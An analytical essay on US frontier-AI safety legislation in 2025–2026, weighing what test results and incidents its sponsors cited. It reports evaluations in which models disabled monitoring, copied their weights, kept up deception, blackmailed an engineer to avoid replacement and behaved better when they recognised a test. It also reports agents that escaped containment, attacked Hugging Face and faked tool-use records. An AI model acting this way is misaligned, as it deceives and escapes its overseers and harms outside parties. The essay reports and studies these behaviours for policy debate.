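Senator Hawley said in his office's release that AI's risks "continue to grow unchecked and underreported". Blumenthal said companies' products "often lack basic due diligence and testing". Neither named a test, a model or a company. According to the memo the sponsors gave Axios, the programme would "collect data on the likelihood of adverse AI incidents", including loss of control and weaponization, but the passages Axios quoted contain no such data. Nextgov reported no test either.

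Hawley and Blumenthal launched their testing bill without citing any test results. They argued that Congress and the public didn't know enough, and a list of results would have fit awkwardly with that argument. But the argument still needs evidence about what companies were failing to test or report, and the senators didn't provide any.

Blumenthal's complaint about testing is hard to reconcile with the practices of the companies the bill would mainly affect. By September 2025 the leading American developers were publishing long system cards, some over a hundred pages. He may have had consumer chatbots in mind, since he and Hawley were also worried about those, but most of them would fall below the bill's threshold. His word "underreported" is easier to defend, because developers decided for themselves which tests to run and which results to publish, and no federal law required them to publish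 anything.

S. 2938 does not include the public database of information about models and significant incidents that the 2023 framework promised. It also does not require companies to report alarming discoveries. At the July 2023 hearing, Blumenthal complained that companies had no duty to report such discoveries and nowhere to report them. All three witnesses nodded when he asked whether there should be a duty.

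### Where the bill's vocabulary came from

The bill's most unusual terms (scheming, subverting shutdown and self-replication) also appear in research that developers and evaluators had published. The record doesn't show that the sponsors took them from those studies, and two of the three ideas had come up at the hearing in July 2023, before most of the research existed.

| Idea in S. 2938 | At the July 2023 hearing | Published tests before the bill |
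|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | Blumenthal spoke of "self-replicating" AI and cited Claude's model card | Tests of GPT-4 and Claude in 2023; Apollo's weight-copying test in 2024 |
| Subverting shutdown | Blumenthal feared AI "programmed to resist any turning off" | Apollo's oversight test in 2024; Anthropic's blackmail test in 2025 |
| Scheming | Nobody used the word | Apollo in 2024; Apollo and OpenAI in 2025 |

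The philosopher Joe Carlsmith helped popularise the term "scheming" with a long report on the subject in late 2023. Apollo Research then used the term for a set of experiments that received wide press coverage. A Senate aide drafting a bill in 2025 could have picked it up from the report, the experiments, the press coverage or a lobbyist.

Apollo published its tests in December 2024 under the title *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*. The researchers gave a model a goal and then let it discover, from files it read while working, that the people in charge wanted something different. In one test the model could respond by switching off a monitoring system, and in another by copying what appeared to be its own weights over a replacement model. The computers were simulated, so nothing escaped.

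Five of the six models that Apollo tested, all but OpenAI's GPT-4o, schemed in at least one experiment. OpenAI's o1 tried to disable the monitoring in about 5% of runs and to copy its weights in about 2%. After scheming, it kept up the deception in more than 85% of its answers to follow-up questions.

Apollo's setup made scheming somewhat more likely. In most of the experiments, Apollo told the model to achieve its goal at all costs, and the conflict was hard to miss. More worryingly, some models occasionally schemed without that instruction. Still, Apollo designed the tests to find out whether models could scheme, and did not claim that they did so in ordinary use.

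Anthropic published its best-known test in May 2025, in the system card for Claude Opus 4. The model played an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails showing that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. In runs where the emails said the replacement model was more capable and shared its values, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the engineer 84% of the time.

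That figure comes from a situation Anthropic deliberately built so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When the company allowed a wider range of options, the model strongly preferred milder ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The result shows that training had not removed the behaviour, but it doesn't measure how likely an office assistant is to blackmail anyone.

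The blackmail finding is also an imperfect fit for S. 2938. Blackmail isn't deception, so it is doubtful that the bill's definition of scheming would cover it. The clause on subverting oversight or shutdown mechanisms probably would, if threatening the person who controls the mechanism counts as subverting it.

The third study appeared twelve days before the senators introduced their bill. Apollo and OpenAI trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a set of rules against covert behaviour, such as hiding relevant information from a user or secretly breaking an instruction. Across 26 evaluations unlike the ones used in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

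Some of this improvement is probably real, but the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this recognition itself made them behave better. Part of the thirtyfold improvement for o3 may therefore reflect a greater ability to recognise tests. Some serious failures also remained.

The 2%, 13% and 84% figures cannot be compared with one another, because they come from different models in different situations, with different instructions and different definitions of bad behaviour. The Energy Department could produce comparable figures by running the same scenarios on every company's models every year. The studies therefore provide a good argument for the programme in S. 2938, whether or not one finds their individual results frightening. The last study also gives the department reason for caution, because a model that recognises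 a federal test might pass it and behave differently afterwards. The bill would give officials access to the model's weights and training details, which might help them detect this.

The system card for Claude Opus 4 was even more useful to the senators because it reported that Apollo had advised Anthropic not to release an early version of the model, either to customers or for use inside the company. Apollo gave this advice because it had found so much scheming and deception when it tested that version. Anthropic wrote that it had largely fixed the underlying problems in the final model.

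Supporters of a mandate could point out that the public knew about this warning only because Anthropic chose to publish it, and that Anthropic alone decided whether the problem had been fixed. Opponents could reply that voluntary testing had worked, since an outside evaluator found a fault and the developer dealt with it before release. The first argument is stronger if one doubts that every developer would do the same under commercial pressure. The sponsors left this case out of their launch statements, although it involved a real release decision made four months before the bill and bore directly on their proposal.

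### The campaign for a vote in 2026

For most of the bill's first year, its sponsors argued for it publicly in general terms. "It's here," Hawley told Raw Story in *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026). "There needs to be legislation on this."

That changed after July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 10 September Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI through a Senate subcommittee he led. "The American people deserve to know the details," he wrote in a letter to Altman, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that he asked 16 questions and wanted answers by 1 October. OpenAI told the press that it had already investigated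 the incident and published a detailed report.

Days later, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote on S. 2938. In the letter, which Solender quoted on 15 September, they wrote that recent hacking by "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about whether agents could "wreak havoc on our cyber infrastructure". They were now arguing from events, and this was much more specific than anything they had said at the launch. Their mention of lingering doubts could be read as an admission that the earlier evidence had not been enough to persuade people.

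The passages that Solender quoted contain no figures. Ten House members from both parties used the same episode more carefully in a letter dated 15 September that called for AI safeguards in general. They cited an independent review by METR and Redwood Research, another evaluation group. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*, the reviewers found that agents had successfully faked records of their tool use in about 7% of the transcripts examined, though they called this small-scale. Readers can check the House letter's description against the review more easily than they can check a phrase like "rogue AI agent swarms".

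The incident is also imperfect evidence for the bill, because it happened during a developer's own test, which S. 2938 would not have prevented. It better supports the senators' complaint about industry-led evaluations, since the people in charge of the test failed to contain it. But government testers would face the same problem, because a red team at the Energy Department would also give powerful agents hacking tasks, and the bill has no rules for containing them.

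Up to September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal had argued mostly from forecasts and from the lack of public information. The closest thing to a test result in their early record was Amodei's study. Witnesses, not senators, described it, and its numbers had been seen only in a few private briefings. These arguments are a reasonable basis for requesting a testing programme, though they would be a poor basis for banning a model, which S. 2938 doesn't try to do.

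Their bill still had no clear path to a vote after the letter. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, had reported on 10 September that sources thought only a different proposal had a chance before 2027. Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune were still drafting that proposal.

### Hawley's turn to liability

In a *Washington Post* article on 29 September and at a subcommittee hearing the next day, Hawley set out the liability proposal behind his later bill with Chris Murphy. Companies would be liable if they designed AI agents recklessly and the agents caused harm. Users who deployed agents recklessly would be liable too. According to MeriTalk, prosecutors could also bring criminal charges against a company that knew its agents were capable of criminal conduct and failed to create reasonable safeguards.

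"At the end of the day, they're a product," Hawley said of the agents, giving the examples of one that crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank. He said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, and he was impatient with executives who talked about "the end of the world" while avoiding blame. He also rejected proposals that he said would give AI companies an antitrust exemption and a role in writing their own rules.

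This was more a change of emphasis than of mind for Senator Josh Hawley, who was already enthusiastic about lawsuits in 2023. In September 2025, the same month S. 2938 was introduced, he had joined Dick Durbin, a Democrat from Illinois, in introducing the AI LEAD Act. Hawley's office said the bill would classify AI systems as products, so that people could bring liability claims when the systems caused harm.

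To argue for liability, Hawley doesn't have to show in advance that a kind of model is dangerous, because each court would look at harm that had already happened. This suits his examples, since a bank can prove that it was offline and add up its losses. Liability would be much less useful against the biological attack that Amodei had described to him.

Hawley's proposal would also make testing more important. To convict a company, prosecutors would have to prove that it knew what its agents could do, and the obvious proof would be the company's own evaluations. A developer could avoid creating evidence against itself by testing little, then say it hadn't known. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but it is hard to prove that the ignorance was deliberate. Compulsory testing under S. 2938 would remove much of the incentive to stay ignorant, because the Energy Department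 would send each developer a formal report on its model's risks.

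## The 2026 alternatives: outside auditors, a duty of care and shutdown powers

S. 2938 would have the Energy Department test AI models, but several 2026 proposals would leave most of the testing to others. Depending on the proposal, the federal government would license private auditors, hold developers legally responsible for preventing catastrophes, or order a developer to shut down a dangerous model.

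There is a good practical case for this, because an office that had to test every leading model could easily become a bottleneck. An office that only supervised auditors could be much smaller, but its staff would know much less about the models. They would have to rely on others, often the developer, to tell them that a model had become dangerous.

### From the June draft to the Frontier Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The draft was 269 pages long, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office lists provisions on school courses, layoffs and fraud, as well as those on frontier models. On 23 July, the sponsors introduced a shorter House bill that covers only frontier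 models, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925.

Both versions have the same basic design. A large developer would have to publish and follow a *safety framework*, a document explaining which capabilities the company considers too dangerous, how it checks for them and what it does when it finds them. A private *independent verification organisation*, licensed by the Commerce Department, would judge whether the framework was good enough. The sponsors changed much of the rest in about seven weeks.

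| | June draft | Frontier Act (July) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a framework | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years |
| Who must hire a licensed auditor | The same developers | Only those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years |
| Money for CAISI | $100 million a year, 2027–2029 | None |
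| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None |
| Power to suspend a model | None | Emergency orders by the Commerce Secretary |
| State laws | Overrides laws aimed at model development, for three years | Overrides a narrower set of laws, with no end date |

The most important change between the June draft and the July bill is the loss of funding. In the June draft, CAISI would have licensed the auditors, evaluated AI systems and hired experts on special pay. The July bill gives the licensing to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but the only sentence creating that post is in the definitions. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises this. The bill authorises no budget, and its fees on developers would cover only the cost of keeping a register of them.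 Yet the Under Secretary would have to write rules for frameworks, auditors and modified models within 180 days of enactment. By contrast, S. 5616 would have given its office a Senate-confirmed head and authorised $50 million.

The essay also points out that the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. One threshold, 10^26 training operations, is more likely to become too high than too low as training methods improve. Officials could not extend coverage to a dangerous model trained with less compute, though they could exempt a large model that turned out to be harmless.

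### What the auditors would judge

Developers above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending would need a yearly compliance audit. The audit would establish only whether the company had followed its own framework, which is easy to do if the framework has few requirements. The licensed organisations would judge whether the largest developers' frameworks, governance and safeguards were adequate, which is harder.

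The bill counts safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its "catastrophic risk". This is the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, when a model helps with a weapon, commits certain crimes without human oversight, or escapes control. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits but had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage would be $10 billion, so the model would pass. If the chance were 10%, the expected damage would be $100 billion and the model would fail.

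An auditor would therefore need a probability of catastrophe, which none of the tests cited by the earlier bills' sponsors provides. RAND's experts scored attack plans from 1 to 9, and nobody knows how to convert a half-point change into a probability of mass death. The comparison also weighs benefits to the company and its customers against risks to people who may belong to neither group. Auditors would probably rely on professional judgment.

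The definition is better on uplift because it excludes information that people can already get in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion resembles the baseline in S. 5616 and would stop an auditor from treating a model's answer as a catastrophe when the same information is in a textbook.

The auditor would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it planned to address any faults, and the auditor would have another seven to say whether the plan was enough. The public would get a redacted copy of the report. Audits would cover released models as well as internal use, which neither S. 5616 nor S. 2938 properly addresses.

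But the bill doesn't expressly require the auditor to run its own tests. To get a licence, an auditor would have to submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, and developers would have to give it access to their records, staff and systems. A diligent auditor could use that access to test the models itself, but if a less diligent one mostly read the company's results, MIRI's complaint about companies grading their own homework would still apply.

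The bill also doesn't expressly require a developer to fix what the auditor finds. A developer could face fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond, but one that responded promptly with an inadequate plan would apparently owe nothing. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, made the general point in September that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools," as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The Frontier Act has one such tool, the emergency order, but officials could use it only in extreme cases.

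### Who pays the auditors

Supporters of private auditors argue that companies and nonprofits can build expertise faster than a government office. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* cites the "greater capacity, and competitive incentives" of the industry's specialists. Fathom, which welcomed the bill as a blueprint for independent verification, likes that it doesn't "freeze a single testing method into statute". Competing auditors could improve their methods, and Commerce could revoke an auditor's licence if its work proved poor.

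This argument is persuasive about test methods. Most tests that were useful in 2023 no longer are, so a law that prescribed them would now be outdated. But the Energy Department could also update its tests under S. 2938. The advantage of private auditors is in hiring, since they could pay more than the government and wouldn't have to wait for Congress to appropriate money.

An obvious objection is that the developer would choose the auditor and presumably pay it. For the compliance audit, the bill bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the result. It has no such payment rule for the licensed organisations and leaves their conflicts of interest to later regulations. Even with the payment ban, a developer could hire a more lenient auditor next time. If six developers were large enough to need an auditor, one that displeased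 a single client could lose a sixth of its potential market.

Commerce would have to revoke the licence of an auditor whose approved models turned out not to be safe enough, unless the auditor had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy. That would give auditors a good reason to report faults, and might even lead them to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves. But they would lose their licences only if somebody discovered the failure, whereas clients pay them regularly, so the fees would probably influence them more in ordinary years.

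The bill also protects licensed auditors from most lawsuits. If an auditor missed a danger and people died, their families would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. An auditor that had followed the rules would, by definition, not be liable. Some protection is probably necessary, because no small firm could insure itself against a catastrophe. But it leaves licensing as nearly the only means of keeping auditors honest, and an Under Secretary without a budget would supervise the licences.

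Congress could solve much of this by having Commerce choose the auditor and pay it from fees charged to developers. The June draft would have let CAISI collect fees from both developers and auditors, so the idea is close to what the sponsors had in mind.

Private auditors are also limited because judging whether an answer would help somebody build a nuclear weapon may require classified knowledge. S. 2938 provides for classified testing at the department that oversees the nuclear laboratories, but the Frontier Act doesn't. There may also be too few auditors at first, because an organisation must be skilled at testing frontier models and independent of the industry that employs most people with that skill. The duty to hire an auditor would begin no earlier than a year after Commerce licensed the first organisation able to take on the work. It would never begin if no applicant qualified or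 if an unsympathetic Under Secretary approved none.

A paper that Bogen co-wrote warns that the industry could capture the people who check it, and that the rules could become "regulatory moats" by imposing costs that established companies can bear but newcomers can't. Costs to newcomers are a smaller problem in this bill, since only the largest developers would face the most expensive audits, but the risk of capture is harder to dismiss. OpenAI supports the Frontier Act, though this doesn't prove that the audits would be weak, since a company may simply prefer one national rule to many state ones. By contrast, the industry complained in June about the draft's "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

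### The power to stop a model

The most important addition to the July bill is an emergency power that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". An auditor that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

The Secretary would start with a provisional order. She would normally have to give the developer a warning and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this if there wasn't time. The order would lapse within 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days of receiving it, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. To keep the restriction in place, she would need a written finding and a final order. The final order would last 90 days, and she could renew it only with a new finding. Defying an order could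 cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could lead to up to ten years in prison.

Until there was a final order, courts could hear only constitutional objections. A developer stopped by mistake could therefore lose six weeks of business with that model before a judge considered whether the facts supported the Secretary's order. That delay may be reasonable in a real emergency, but the bill defines "imminent" loosely, as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Because a catastrophic risk is itself only a risk of disaster, a model that poses one today literally meets the definition even if the disaster might be years away. A court would probably require more urgency than that, but Congress should write the requirement into the definition.

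The Secretary might also have little evidence of her own. The bill would require a technical assessment before a final order only if she had already published methods for it. Otherwise she could rely on auditors, companies' reports and whatever existing staff could find out. She would have to show "adequate evidence" at the hearing, which would be easier for an agency with its own testing laboratory. The sponsors cut money from the June draft that would have paid for such a laboratory.

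In return, the bill would protect developers by making this the only procedure through which any federal official, including the President, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials have already restricted models by other means. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models after, according to the company, Amazon researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic said it couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month, as reported in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The Frontier Act might not prevent a repeat, since officials could cite foreign access as their reason instead of an imminent catastrophe.

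### When the evidence is an incident

A few days before Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill, the public learned of an incident that sponsors of several AI bills would cite as a reason to act. During an internal OpenAI test of how well its AI agents could break into computer systems, the agents got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a real company. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August, dates the attack to 11–13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July.

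An independent investigation published by METR in August found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and cosponsor of the Frontier Act, cited the incident in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). She said a leading system "broke out of its own developer's testing environment" and that such incidents shouldn't stay "behind closed doors". Neither Obernolte nor Trahan mentioned a particular incident or test in their statements. The incident probably didn't inspire the emergency power, because the bill's text is time-stamped 22 July, one day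 after OpenAI's disclosure, and a day is too little time to draft 16 pages of procedure.

Houchin's remark fits the bill's 72-hour reporting rule, but less of the information would become public than she implied. Developers would report confidentially to the Under Secretary, and Congress would get anonymised totals once a year from 2028. State attorneys general could ask to receive the individual reports.

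After the damage to Hugging Face, critics could no longer credibly claim, from July on, that current agents were unable to attack a real company without a person directing each step. Critics can answer the 84% blackmail figure for Claude Opus 4 by saying that Anthropic built the situation to produce it, but they can't say the same about the damage to Hugging Face, which had no part in the test.

But an incident is a much worse guide than a score to how often something happens. One escape would suggest a rate of 10% if OpenAI had run ten comparable evaluations and 0.01% if it had run 10,000, yet the headline would be the same. The figure of 700 out of 1,200 agents (58%) doesn't solve this problem, because the agents were exchanging messages and one agent's behaviour could spread to hundreds of others. Statistically, the attack is closer to one event than to 700 independent ones.

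The incident is also weaker evidence of what agents do unprompted than the phrase "rogue AI" suggests. OpenAI said that the evaluation "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". The agents were instructed to attack something, but they attacked something outside the test. This was a failure of containment and monitoring as much as a fact about the model, so a better score on a capability test would not have prevented it, though auditors who inspected the test environment might have.

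The incident involved a model still inside the company, so it is better evidence for the 2026 proposals than for requiring a licence to release. Under the Frontier Act, a loss of control would be reportable wherever it happened, and the Secretary could suspend internal use. But governments that base policy on incidents have to wait for them, and a year without one might mean that models had become safer, that companies had been lucky, or that a victim hadn't noticed. Officials can instead run a test every month and compare the results.

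### The Kill Switch and Stop Rogue AI bills

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on the same day as the Frontier Act. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, and companies that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day. In the remarks Roll Call quotes, Lieu warns that AI systems can "go rogue" and "even resist human intervention", but neither sponsor mentions the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had explained two days earlier.

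The bill is poorly suited to that attack, which began in a test of an unreleased model. It excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It would also cover only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If each new model counted as a new system, the most capable one on sale might not be covered until it was nearly obsolete.

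The two House bills would also conflict if Congress passed both as introduced. The Frontier Act would make an emergency order from Commerce the only way to stop a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly referred to that section of the Act. A Homeland Security shutdown order on the same ground would therefore presumably be unenforceable.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, and Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, announced the milder Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September. It would ask NIST to develop guidelines for finding AI agents on a network, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, the sponsors cited the Hugging Face incident as an example of AI launching cyberattacks independently, without humans noticing or stepping in. The word "independently"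 leaves out the instructions OpenAI had given the agents. The point about humans not noticing is stronger, and better monitoring would address it.

### The Senate talks

In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar spent September negotiating a bill that would go further than any of these. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters account based on two Senate aides, a person familiar with the talks and a lobbyist. The bill would give developers of the most advanced models a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

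A duty of care makes a company answerable if it fails to take sensible precautions, and a court or regulator decides later what was sensible. This is flexible because it doesn't dictate which tests to run, but on its own, like liability, it would come too late to prevent a pandemic. The power to block a release would fill that gap. A quick route to court would protect developers better than the Frontier Act's 45 days without ordinary judicial review, though judges would have to rule quickly on technical evidence. Their rulings would depend on how sure officials had to be before blocking a model. The negotiators hadn't yet agreed how much power the government should have.

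They were also divided over who should run the tests. Klobuchar said that any agreement had to make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Her condition would put the Senate bill closer to S. 2938 than to the Frontier Act on this point. It seems right for a bill that lets officials block a product, because they should not have to rely on the seller's tests.

The reports don't connect the negotiators' proposal to any particular test result or incident. Cruz said the aim was to deal with catastrophic biological or nuclear threats, which recalls the Romney framework. He didn't mention cyberattacks in that description, although a cyberattack was why many members of Congress were paying attention that month. No text of the proposal had appeared by mid-September.

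### State laws and the weeks after the election

The House sponsors' hardest problem was that their draft would limit state laws for three years. In June, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the limit a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Then 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

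The July bill would override fewer kinds of state law, but the override would be permanent. States could no longer impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the sponsors meant. Those states could argue that the word "new" leaves their existing laws in force.

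The timing could also leave a gap in audit rules. The limit on states has no delayed start, so it would presumably apply from enactment, while the federal duty to publish a framework would begin a year later. If the Under Secretary took the full 180 days to write the rules and licensed the first auditor that same day, the largest developers would not have to hire an auditor for about 18 months. For the first 12 of those months, a developer might face no state or federal rule on audits. For the remaining six, the only federal audit would be the yearly check that the company was following its own framework.

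Trahan changed position after Democrats won both chambers in November. On 19 November she published a new summary under which the federal rules would be a minimum and states could keep stricter laws. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise, the revised version would also expand incident reporting and require audits of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. She hadn't released bill text by late November.

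Obernolte was trying to move faster and hoped the House would approve the summer bill before the new Congress met on 3 January, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. The report describes a bill with $100 million a year for CAISI, which matches the June draft and not H.R. 9925. Vedomosti may have confused the two, or Obernolte may have wanted to restore the money.

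Lieu also wanted a vote on his kill switch proposal before January. On 18 November, House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post. He was drafting another bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that would leave stricter state laws in place. Moran, his Republican partner, became a co-chair of a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help Congress work out what happened when an AI system fails. Any bill Congress passes in 2027 will need either the signature of the president, who has dismissed the danger as a hoax, or enough votes to override his veto.

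## The case for keeping government testing voluntary

The Trump administration already reviews some AI models before release, but only if their developers agree. Among opponents of compulsory testing, libertarian writers argue that it amounts to licensing, the White House worries about losing ground to China, and investors in start-ups worry about the cost. Some of these critics also dislike voluntary reviews, so part of their case is against any government testing.

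### President Trump's position

Trump set out his policy in Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which he signed on 2 June. Under the order, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability, so a model whose only dangerous abilities were in biology would not qualify. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement.

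Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" of it, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026). *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI czar, David Sacks. Trump said he didn't want a "blocker" in the way of the American lead over China. The May draft had also ruled out licensing, and the two versions were nearly identical, though the review period fell from 90 days to 30.

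On 29 September, after months of incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside systems, Trump vowed not to "stifle" the technology and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord cannot be enforced in court. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

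The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the one-page text. Each company agreed to:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and make sure that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways;
- have an internal team check that this monitoring works;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check it as well;
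- give an independent committee of its board the job of overseeing all this.

The accord gives government testers no role. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it doesn't set up a common auditor or specify a testing method. None of the four commitments covers publishing an auditor's findings or sending them to officials. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he didn't name members or explain what it would do.

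Supporters of the accord disagreed about how much it had settled. Sacks, who advises Trump on AI and did not sign it, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start". According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Within about two weeks, Anthropic was pitching a draft bill to members of Congress, so at least one signatory does not think voluntary measures are enough. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays a Politico report that the draft would make developers test their models and let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a dangerous one.

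### Licensing under another name

Reason, a libertarian magazine, attacked S. 2938 the week Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it. Its article *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* said the bill would require developers to submit their models "for testing and approval before deployment" and quoted Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, who called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". Chemical Facility Security News noted that the bill doesn't let the Energy Department regulate AI developers directly, but that nothing in it prohibits the department from trying.

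Reason's word "approval" is wrong, because S. 2938 sets no passing score and has no clearance step. Ball's phrase is harder to dismiss, because the bill doesn't define developers' duty to participate, and a hostile Energy Secretary could use that to hold up a model for months. Congress could fix this by listing what developers must hand over and letting them release the model after a fixed number of days. Ball's objection is therefore strong against this draft but much weaker against compulsory testing in general. The foundation where he works has since praised the Frontier Act, which would make the largest developers hire licensed auditors.

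Objections to licensing apply more strongly to a newer House bill, the American AI Security Act. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before releasing it or deploying a substantially modified version. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to check whether the model has serious cyber capabilities or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. Otherwise, the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, which is close to a licensing requirement.

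The same objection applies to the voluntary system. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare article, calls the administration's framework a "de facto" licensing system. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticised what he called the "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" around the June order. Michelle De Mooy, a policy consultant, writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that companies probably cooperate because they would lose more by resisting.

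Events in June support them. At the government's request, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 and limited the model to a small group of vetted partners, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he did not object to extensive safety testing but didn't "like the idea of the government picking the customers". No statute governed how long the delay could last or how OpenAI could appeal. Anyone who objects mainly to unchecked official power should probably prefer a well-drafted law to this arrangement.

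### Delay and the race with China

Reason predicted that S. 2938 would set America back in the global AI race. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), an opinion piece, goes further and argues that the only way to counter Chinese AI is to speed up, and that a 30-day pause gives China more time to steal from American companies and overtake them. The piece was criticising Trump's own voluntary reviews, so if its argument is right, those should end too.

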